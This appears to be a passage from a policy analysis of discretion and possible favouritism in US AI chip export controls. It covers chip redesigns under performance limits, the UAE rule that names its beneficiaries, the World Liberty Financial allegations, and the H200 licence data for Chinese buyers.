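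Baranek and Titl (2024), in *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that favouritism toward connected firms raised the price of Czech contracts by 6 percent of the estimated cost, with no gain in quality. The harm was smaller where the European Union part-funded the project and a higher level of government supervised it. Italy's requirement to invite a minimum number of bidders seems to have had a similar effect. These findings favour giving officials discretion within rules and oversight, rather than unlimited judgment or a pure checklist.

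### From thousands of contracts to a few chip licences

Public computing programmes resemble these cases fairly closely, because they make many small awards and career staff or outside reviewers usually choose the winners. The findings from Punjab and Brazil are a reason for caution about adding approvals to every small grant, though neither case involved judging scientific merit.

Chip licences are less similar to these cases. The military consequences of a chip sale may take years to appear, if anyone can trace them at all, whereas a hospital soon learns whether a medicine works and a buyer can compare prices immediately. Officials therefore get little feedback on chip licences and can easily defend a bad decision. The sums are also much larger. An increase of 4 percentage points in the chance of approval is worth $2 million on a $50 million exemption but $200 million on a $5 billion licence,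 so a company will spend more to get it.

Large decisions also attract the attention of presidents and ministers, so the tariff study is a better guide than studies of local purchasing officers. The USTR answered directly to the president. Fotak and colleagues warn that their data cover a single administration. In a later summary for the Cato Institute, they said they were still obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions handled under President Biden. Their result shows that American institutions allowed favouritism on this scale, but it does not show that every administration would engage in it. Publicity might restrain favouritism in a famous case, but licensing files, unlike the tariff requests, are confidential.

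Favouritism of the size found in the tariff study would be almost impossible to detect statistically in chip licensing. Suppose half of all applicants have political connections, which raise their chance of approval from 14.6 to 18.6 percent. A researcher would need about 2,700 applications for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. BIS expected 100 extra applications a year, so collecting that many would take 27 years. With only a few companies making the most advanced chips, there would also be too few unconnected firms to compare with the connected ones. An investigator would have to rely on the file for each decision, including who met whom, what agency staff recommended and whether the stated reasons match those in similar cases.

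## Can a general rule be shaped for one party?

Licensing files are confidential, but anyone can read an export rule and work out whom it helps. If a company can get a rule written around its own product or name, it no longer has to persuade a licensing officer, and the benefit applies to every later order. US chip controls since 2022 are a fairly good test of whether drafters are harder to influence than licensing officers, because they range from purely numerical limits to a rule that lists its beneficiaries by name.

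### Chips built to fit the limit

Total processing performance measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, weighted by the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and L is the length of the numbers in bits. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Nvidia's A100 can do 156 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is the same, so Nvidia could not lower the rating by quoting a different number format.

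In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence for China if a chip scored at least 4,800 on this calculation and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia changed only the data transfer speed. It sold China the A800 and H800, which the Congressional Research Service describes as versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

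A year later BIS dropped the link test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many small chips. The new controls covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. They also covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, with a density of about 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368, just over 1 percent below the 2,400 limit.

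| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Position under the rule of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | At or over both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Under the 2023 limits, which did not cover links |

Because the limits were public, Nvidia could design chips to fall just below them without influencing anybody. AMD did the same, and the Congressional Research Service notes reports that a Chinese memory maker recalculated its chips' features for the same purpose. A badly placed limit is at least easy to spot, and when BIS closed the gap in 2023, the change applied to every chipmaker at once.

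The January 2026 limits look more like a rule drawn around particular products. BIS set the TPP limit at 21,000, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. The drafters probably looked at which chips were on sale and set the limit just above them, though they could have arrived at the same number by starting from military risk. We can't tell from the number alone whether AMD asked for it or BIS chose to treat AMD and Nvidia alike.

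Drafting a rule also gives some people advance warning of its timing, and they can profit from that even if nobody has bent the text. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes time to develop controls and that firms may anticipate them, which lets Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and chips.

### The Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to allocate chips by category. It exempted its top tier of countries from licensing and applied a presumption of denial to its bottom tier, which included China and Russia. For the middle tier, which covered most of the world, the Biden administration limited the total TPP of the chips a buyer could receive. This removed most of the incentive to redesign a chip, because a buyer of chips half as powerful would get twice as many but no more computing power.

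Each middle-tier country had a basic quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Under an exemption for small orders, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the national quota. This would have let a university buy a sizeable cluster, but a large buyer would have been tempted to split its orders among several subsidiaries to qualify for the exemption.

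Data-centre operators could exceed the quota if BIS approved their security. Companies based in the top tier could apply for a universal status that let them build in many countries under one approval. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Operators based in the middle tier could apply for a national status, which allowed each up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027.

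These conditions were general, but they affected companies unequally. A cloud company with a million chips could put 70,000 of them in the UAE, while one with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 18 countries in the top tier were partners on intelligence, security and semiconductors, but no formula determined the list. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle tier, as were Israel and Switzerland. Still, favouring a country is an imprecise way to help a company, because its competitors there benefit too.

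Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the framework. According to The National (2026), they argued that it would make American technology harder to supply to allies, who would then turn to China. The argument suited both companies' wish to sell abroad, but that doesn't make it wrong. Governments in the middle tier also disliked their ranking. The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Its reasons included damage to relations with dozens of countries and its view that the framework would stifle American innovation.

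The companies got much of what they had lobbied for, but a new president with a different view of export controls had also taken office. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the lobbying caused the change. There is public evidence of the lobbying and the change, but not of how far the lobbying led to it.

The withdrawal also left BIS with more discretion than a formal repeal would have. According to the law firm Covington (2026), BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, but by July 2026 it had neither legally rescinded the rule nor issued a replacement. The regulations therefore still required a licence to send the most advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. BIS enforced that requirement for some groups of countries but not others, and exporters could not tell which from the regulations alone.

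### Agreements with the United Arab Emirates

Governments began negotiating chip sales to the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had wanted American chips for years, mainly for G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Tahnoon is the country's national security adviser and its president's brother. American officials worried about G42's ties to China. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei after they raised their concerns, and the Biden administration agreed to a framework for access under strict security conditions.

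In May 2025 Donald Trump visited the Gulf, and the US and the UAE announced a new framework for cooperation on AI. Press reports described a plan for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times the UAE's entire basic quota through 2027 under the Diffusion Framework. About 100,000 of the chips each year would go to G42. The UAE also promised to match its investment in AI at home with investment in American data centres. In August 2026 members of Congress were still asking for the text of any agreements on export controls.

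The framework did not itself release any chips, because rules from before 2025 still required a licence for each sale. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the delays that followed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, with security and reporting conditions. It reportedly did so only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. An official with discretion over a licence can ask for things that have little to do with the risk of the sale. Here officials did so on behalf of the government, and no one has shown that they sought anything for themselves.

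The US and UAE governments met again in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a State Department statement in which the United States promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". By July, only a first batch of chips had reached G42.

By then the United States was at war with Iran, and the UAE had joined the fighting on the American side. Emirati officials asked the White House directly for a better export status, and this time they got it, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. They pointed out that India had received better treatment after becoming a Major Defense Partner, a status the UAE had held since September 2024.

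### A rule with names in it

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which exports need a licence. On 10 July 2026 it removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and moved it to Country Group A:5, which includes close US allies. No other Middle Eastern state had this status (Semafor, *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, 2026).

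Under BIS's enforcement policy, buyers in A:5 countries generally need no licence for advanced AI chips. If BIS had applied this policy to the UAE, any company there could have bought them without a licence, subject to controls on dangerous users and uses. But *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, keeps the licence requirement for the UAE alone and exempts a list of recipients. To justify keeping it for the most advanced chips, BIS relied on a worldwide requirement from the Diffusion Framework that it had stopped enforcing for most other countries.

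| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| MGX, an investment company chaired by Tahnoon | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | None |
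| Any other company | Licence needed, unless BIS adds the company to the list | Depends on the decision |

Only the first row describes a category. The other rows depend on names, so for companies the rule is in effect a selection. A second Emirati cloud company with the same customers, security and owners as G42 could not buy chips on the same terms by proving this, because BIS published no test that G42 had passed. BIS also did not explain why it listed those eight American companies and not others, although some of the others may have had no plans to build in the UAE. All three Emirati companies that benefit, including Core42, which is part of G42, have ties to Tahnoon. They are also among the country's main AI companies, so a neutral official might have chosen them too.

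Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that the list matters more than the country's new group. G42 and Core42 are supposed to become US companies by April 2027 to keep their access, but the analysis notes that BIS did not specify whether that means American shareholders, an American headquarters or just registration in Delaware. The binding text gives BIS even more discretion, because it does not mention becoming American and provides only that the authorisation expires unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

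Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. For the related exemption covering military and other sensitive goods, BIS said it assesses national security and foreign policy case by case, including the applicant's compliance record. Ordinary licence applications also go to the Departments of Defense and Energy, but the new procedure does not require consulting them. A company applies once for a place on the list, which is much more valuable than a single licence, and fewer departments have a formal say in the decision.

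BIS adopted the rule without public comment, as export control law allows, and classified it as not significant. It estimated that companies would file about 50 fewer licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. Industry analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the greater access could be worth billions of dollars. BIS's estimate answered a narrow legal question about paperwork, and nothing in the rulemaking required the agency to estimate what the access was worth to the listed companies.

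There are two arguments for naming companies in a rule. The UAE is a major trading hub, and smugglers can move goods through it to other countries, so a general rule would have opened the trade to companies nobody had vetted. A published list is also more transparent than a confidential licence. Members of Congress could object to G42's treatment within weeks because it was in the Federal Register. But publishing a favour doesn't give competitors a standard they can use to claim the same treatment.

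### BIS's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons for the change. The UAE was a Major Defense Partner, had helped in the war against Iran, and had worked with the United States for decades. It was also the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS described it as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, with an American export control officer based there. The agency's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

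These are recognisable foreign policy reasons, and a government may lawfully reward an ally. But most of them concern what the UAE has done for the United States, not whether chips sent there might reach China. They also apply to the country as a whole, so they might explain why BIS moved the UAE to a better group, but not why G42 should be able to buy chips freely while another Emirati company has to apply.

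In an August letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, objected that the UAE belonged to none of the international export control regimes, unlike every other country in Group A:5. Members of these regimes coordinate their controls to stop sensitive technology from being diverted. According to the article in Just Security, earlier licences had also limited China's remote access to Emirati data centres, and those limits ended with the licences. Covington notes that exporters still need a licence to supply companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, or if they know the chips will train AI models for Chinese military intelligence. These requirements don't cover Chinese customers who rent computing power for purposes that look civilian.

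### World Liberty Financial

The more serious allegation is that the UAE received favourable treatment because one of its leaders had invested in the president's family business. The Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in 2024. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, an Abu Dhabi company backed by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of it. The deal was not public until the Wall Street Journal reported it on 31 January 2026. *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reported that a company spokesperson confirmed the transaction and that the two men who signed for Tahnoon also held senior positions at G42.

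Fifteen Democratic members of Congress set out the allegation in a letter to the Commerce Department's inspector general on 11 February 2026 (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). The letter cites press reports that about $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities connected with Witkoff. Two G42 executives received seats on World Liberty's five-member board. MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, shortly before the chip agreement of May 2025.

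Witkoff's position raises a separate problem because the main criminal law on conflicts of interest exempts presidents but covers envoys. Witkoff had argued for exporting the chips, according to a 17 November letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2025) that relies on New York Times reporting. World Liberty had announced in May 2025 that he was "fully divesting" from the company, but months later the White House said he was still doing so. No ethics official had signed his financial disclosure form.

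The White House and the company deny any connection. A World Liberty spokesperson told ABC News (*White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*) that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the transaction, and called any link to chip policy "100% false". The White House counsel said the president was not involved in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities. Another White House spokesperson said there were no conflicts of interest because the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children.

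The denial of involvement may well be true, but a trust run by Trump's children doesn't remove his financial interest. His disclosure for 2025 showed more than $1.4 billion in income from cryptocurrency ventures, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). His companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty, including more than $250 million from selling interests in the business, although they shared the money with family members.

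The investment, its timing, the payments and the overlap between G42's management and World Liberty's board are all reasonably well established. Together they show that people with a stake in the president's family business gained from his administration's decisions, but not that anyone offered or demanded the investment in return for chips, or that officials would have decided differently without it. The congressional letters cite no witness or document for either claim and consist mostly of questions. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed the UAE controls with World Liberty or the president's family. According to a 19 August letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), he did not answer when asked whether Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had.

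Other explanations are plausible. The Emirati campaign for chips began under Biden, G42 had cut at least some of its ties to Huawei, and the war gave the administration an obvious reason to reward the UAE. The slow licensing after May 2025 also fits poorly with a simple exchange of money for chips, though resistance from career officials could equally explain it. If investigators proved an exchange, it would be patronage. A shareholder of Circle, another cryptocurrency company, sued on 22 October 2026, alleging that the Emirati deals violated the constitutional ban on payments from foreign governments. That case and any future congressional subpoenas are more likely to produce evidence about intent than further study of the rule's wording.

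### Influence before a rule is written

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned information management. The experts worried mainly that AI companies would secure weak rules or none, rather than rules that kept out competitors. The interviews record what experts believed before the Diffusion Framework existed, so they suggest where to look for influence but don't measure how often it succeeds.

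A November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone lead to capture. It also describes a division of labour within industry. For comments of equal length, trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents 2.3 times as often. A company can therefore file a thin comment under its own name and leave the legal argument to its trade association. Of 779 commenters, 38 made 55 percent of all the citations by organisations to their own work, and those 38 included more civil society groups than businesses.

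Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed anything, because many of the notices never led to a regulation. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to defend themselves in court.

A comment period might therefore not have changed the UAE rule much, but it would have let another Emirati company, or an American one not on the list, ask what standard G42 had met. The public record would then have shown whether BIS answered.

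## Did published criteria constrain chip licences for China?

The UAE rule publicly named its beneficiaries, but when BIS opened the Chinese market to more powerful chips in 2026, it published conditions and kept the buyers' names in confidential licence files. A congressional committee released some of those files that November. The conditions largely determined which chips American companies could sell and where. The number of chips each buyer could have seems to have depended on a limit that BIS had not published, and officials still had to judge whether a buyer was safe.

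### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that officials told Nvidia the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS also restricted AMD's MI308. It acted by is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company without a general rule, so neither company had a published test to meet.

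BIS approved both chips in August in return for a 15 percent payment, but the payment did nothing to keep them out of a supercomputer. Officials may have decided that the risk was smaller than they had thought, or that the money justified it, but without published criteria outsiders could not tell which.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, to approved customers in China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes this as a revenue-sharing agreement that would pay the United States 25 percent. Because US law bars taxes on exports, the government planned to bring the chips, mostly made in Taiwan, through the United States and collect its share as an import tariff, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. Eastland and Ford's *US approved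 AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* lists the payment among the conditions of the January 2026 rule, but the rule's text does not mention it.

The arrangement gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales, but no financial reason to prefer one buyer to another. Nvidia's H200 sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, and a quarter of that is $600 million.

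### What the January rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security set a list of conditions that licence applications for H200-class chips had to meet to get case-by-case review. The table separates the facts that someone with the licence file could check from the questions that officials still had to judge.

| Condition | What can be checked | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Laboratory measurements | Almost nothing |
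| Chip already on sale in the United States | Sales records | Almost nothing |
| Exports to China no more than half of US sales of the same chip, measured in TPP | Shipment records | How to divide the permitted total among buyers |
| No delay to American orders and no diversion of factory capacity | Current orders | What the factories would otherwise have made |
| No military user or purpose | Whether the buyer is on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to buy US goods | Whether an unlisted buyer works for the military |
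| Customer screening and physical security | Whether the buyer has described its procedures | Whether they are good enough |
| Disclosure of remote users in China and seven other countries | Whether the exporter supplied a list | Whether the list is complete |
| Review by BIS and other agencies | Which agencies took part | Whether to approve the sale |

The testing condition is the most objective. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale beyond its fee chooses samples from each shipment and confirms their performance. But BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and any exporter using it then loses case-by-case treatment until it finds another. So an official could delay a company's exports without accusing it of breaking a rule.

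The volume cap limits total exports, but the rule contains no queue, auction or formula for deciding who gets the chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. On that estimate, Nvidia could export about 1 million to China under the cap.

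The supply condition is harder to verify because it covers future orders as well as existing ones. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, argued that a shortage of memory chips would limit the number of licences, according to Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). A provision in the defence bill would have made chip companies put American customers first, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The January rule has a similar aim but relies on the exporter to certify that its own sales comply.

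The rule also states two goals but not how to weigh them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that export controls should protect national security and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An official could therefore refuse almost any large order on national security grounds, or approve it on the grounds that it would strengthen American technology.

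By contrast, the rule is strict about location. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies.

### What the committee released

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data for the period from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell China more than 3.4 million chips. BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 per application. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure ever made under the export control law.

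The table takes its figures for the four named buyers from Eastland and Ford, and its totals from HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German-language news summary. The row for other buyers is the totals minus the four named buyers' figures.

| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
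| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | About 8% |
| Other buyers | About 2.3 million | 607,868 | About 26% |
| All buyers | 3,444,160 | 879,868 | 25.5% |

Alibaba appears to have done far worse than Tencent. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, confirms that Nvidia received approval to ship Alibaba 75,000 H200s. The size of Alibaba's request is less certain, because the figure comes from Eastland and Ford's reading of the data and the committee's announcement doesn't include one.

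Location may explain much of the difference. BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to HeadTopics. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for such orders, so these refusals followed published criteria. HeadTopics does not break down the 1.1 million by company, so Alibaba's part could be anything up to the 875,000 chips it requested but did not receive. If the overall total includes these orders, excluding them raises the share approved from 25.5 percent to about 38 percent.

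An unpublished limit seems to explain most of the rest. In May, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that licence terms capped each approved company at 75,000 chips, a number that does not appear in the January rule. Alibaba received exactly 75,000. Mathur reports that Tencent could buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia, while a Tencent subsidiary could buy about as many from AMD. ByteDance and one of its subsidiaries had the same arrangement. Tencent's perfect record may therefore show only that its suppliers knew how many chips to request.

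If BIS applied the same limit to every large buyer, that is evidence against favouritism among them. But BIS seems to have counted each supplier or each subsidiary separately, which let some groups receive twice as much as Alibaba. If BIS had published the cap, it would have had to specify which of these it counted. Rivals could then have checked whether everyone got the same treatment, and Alibaba could have sought a second supplier. The cap was also generous, since 75,000 H200s have about one and a half times the computing power that the Diffusion Framework allowed most middle-tier countries as a basic quota through 2027.

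The published volume cap explains less. Mathur's breakdown attributes about 225,000 of the approved chips to AMD, leaving at most 655,000 for Nvidia, well below the estimated ceiling of 1 million H200s. BIS could have approved more, though not enough to meet Alibaba's whole request.

### Judging the buyers

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that in January an administration official assured lawmakers that BIS would not approve chips for any military user. Yet Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together received 31 percent of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

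Only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved these sales. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025. It briefly listed the other three companies in February 2026, withdrew that list, and included them again in June, after BIS had approved their licences. Being listed does not ban exports to a company or prove that it would use a particular chip for military purposes. BIS could have approved Tencent without breaking its rule, but only if officials concluded that Tencent was not a military user under BIS's own definition. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, doubts that Commerce carried out any serious security review, but the quantities alone are not enough to establish whether he is right.

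The applications did little to help officials tell buyers apart. According to Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, every one described the risk of diversion as low. Many of Nvidia's applications also named companies that might install the chips, including Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix. New York Times reporters visited both companies' offices and found them empty. Dhar reports that lawmakers criticised Commerce for approving sales involving these companies, but the committee's announcement states only that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts. Requiring a visit to each installer would have been more useful than another certification, and compliance would have been easy to check.

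Nvidia also applied in April to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. Dhar traces part of New Century's past ownership to an investment firm controlled by a relative of a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company already under investigation for smuggling. The application does not show whether BIS approved the sale.

Few of the chips reached China at first, and for several months the Chinese government limited sales more than BIS did. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had made no sales by 24 February, and Quartz found in May that Beijing's hesitation was holding up every purchase. Nvidia began to record revenue once China allowed sales, but has since stopped shipping even the H200s it has licences for.

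### Nvidia's contacts with officials

The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments, and the companies suggested changes. Kessler then asked Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, to explain the companies' position on a call with several US agencies. This account comes from the House committee's summary of Teter's closed-door testimony on 2 December, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

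Consulting a seller can improve a rule because the seller knows what its customers can comply with. But these customers were helping to edit the safeguards meant to restrain them, and BIS had not invited public comment. American companies competing for the same chips might have suggested different changes. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. If it rejected the ones that weakened security, the consultation did little harm.

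Eastland and Ford report that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied intensely before Trump allowed the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler later pressed staff to approve them faster. This pressure could reflect favouritism, but a president can also expect officials to carry out an announced policy promptly. It would be more troubling if Kessler had told staff to skip checks or ignore the results.

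*Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel, 2026) reports Commerce's reply that it based its licensing on the published January rule, which imposes significant extra security requirements. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and that approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The low overall approval rate supports Nvidia's claim about volumes. The data run only to May, five months after Trump's announcement, so to get more than half a year, Nvidia must have been counting from an earlier date or including later licences.

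### The delay over Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities suspect it diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises the account given by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation.

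Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had supported the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated security warnings, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation.

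Nvidia's influence is one possible reason for the delay. According to the committee's summary, Kessler gave Teter permission to contact the officials investigating Megaspeed, who told Teter that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual". Their reply suggests career staff resisted, but it does not show that Teter asked anyone to block the listing. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into what influence Nvidia had.

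But Commerce had not listed any other companies since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), which adds that the United States had also held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters report that Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, complained in July that Trump was using export controls as a bargaining chip with China. A general freeze to help trade talks would be a political choice, possibly a bad one, rather than a favour to Nvidia. A wish to protect a criminal investigation is a weaker explanation, because Megaspeed had known since the June 2025 inspection that it was under suspicion.

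The delay shows how a condition that looks easy to check can still leave room for discretion. The January rule bars these sales to companies on the Entity List, which anyone can look up, but BIS decides who goes on the list and when. Megaspeed was not on it in April 2026, when Nvidia applied to sell chips to New Century Lettall. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) describes a partial remedy proposed by Ricketts, a bill that would have restricted Megaspeed immediately and given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list it. The bill would have applied only to Megaspeed, whereas a general deadline would cover every nomination that other departments make.

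Experts also disagree about how much the listing achieved. McGuire argues that Commerce left out a designation that extends US control to foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

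### Why scrutiny came late

Companies have a fair interest in keeping licence files confidential, since an application reveals customers and quantities. But section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee ask for the files, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains. Representative Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren used this power in December 2025 to demand the H200 licence files. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from Meeks' office, says the law covers applications, approvals, conditions and supporting evidence.

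By July 2026 Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, which competitors, researchers and the public still could not see. Publication also depended on political discretion. The data could become public only if the committee determined that withholding them was "contrary to the national interest", and Mast released them only after press reports had drawn attention to Nvidia's links with Megaspeed.

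In October 2021 the same committee disclosed that BIS had approved 113 licences for suppliers of Huawei and 188 for suppliers of the chipmaker SMIC over about five months. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) reports approval rates of about 70 percent for Huawei's suppliers and about 90 percent for SMIC's, with a combined value of more than $100 billion. These totals started a debate about whether BIS was too lenient, but they could not show whether it treated similar applicants alike. The 2026 data list buyers and quantities, which at least makes it possible to notice the repeated figure of 75,000.

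### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast's AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales before they happen and block them. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send two congressional committees its details, including the buyer, quantity and conditions. According to Congress Docket's *License requirement for exports of covered integrated circuits to countries of concern*, BIS would also have to certify, with an explanation, that the deal included verifiable ways to keep the buyer from supporting China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but it had not become law by late November. Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a licence requirement for advanced chips to the annual defence bill.

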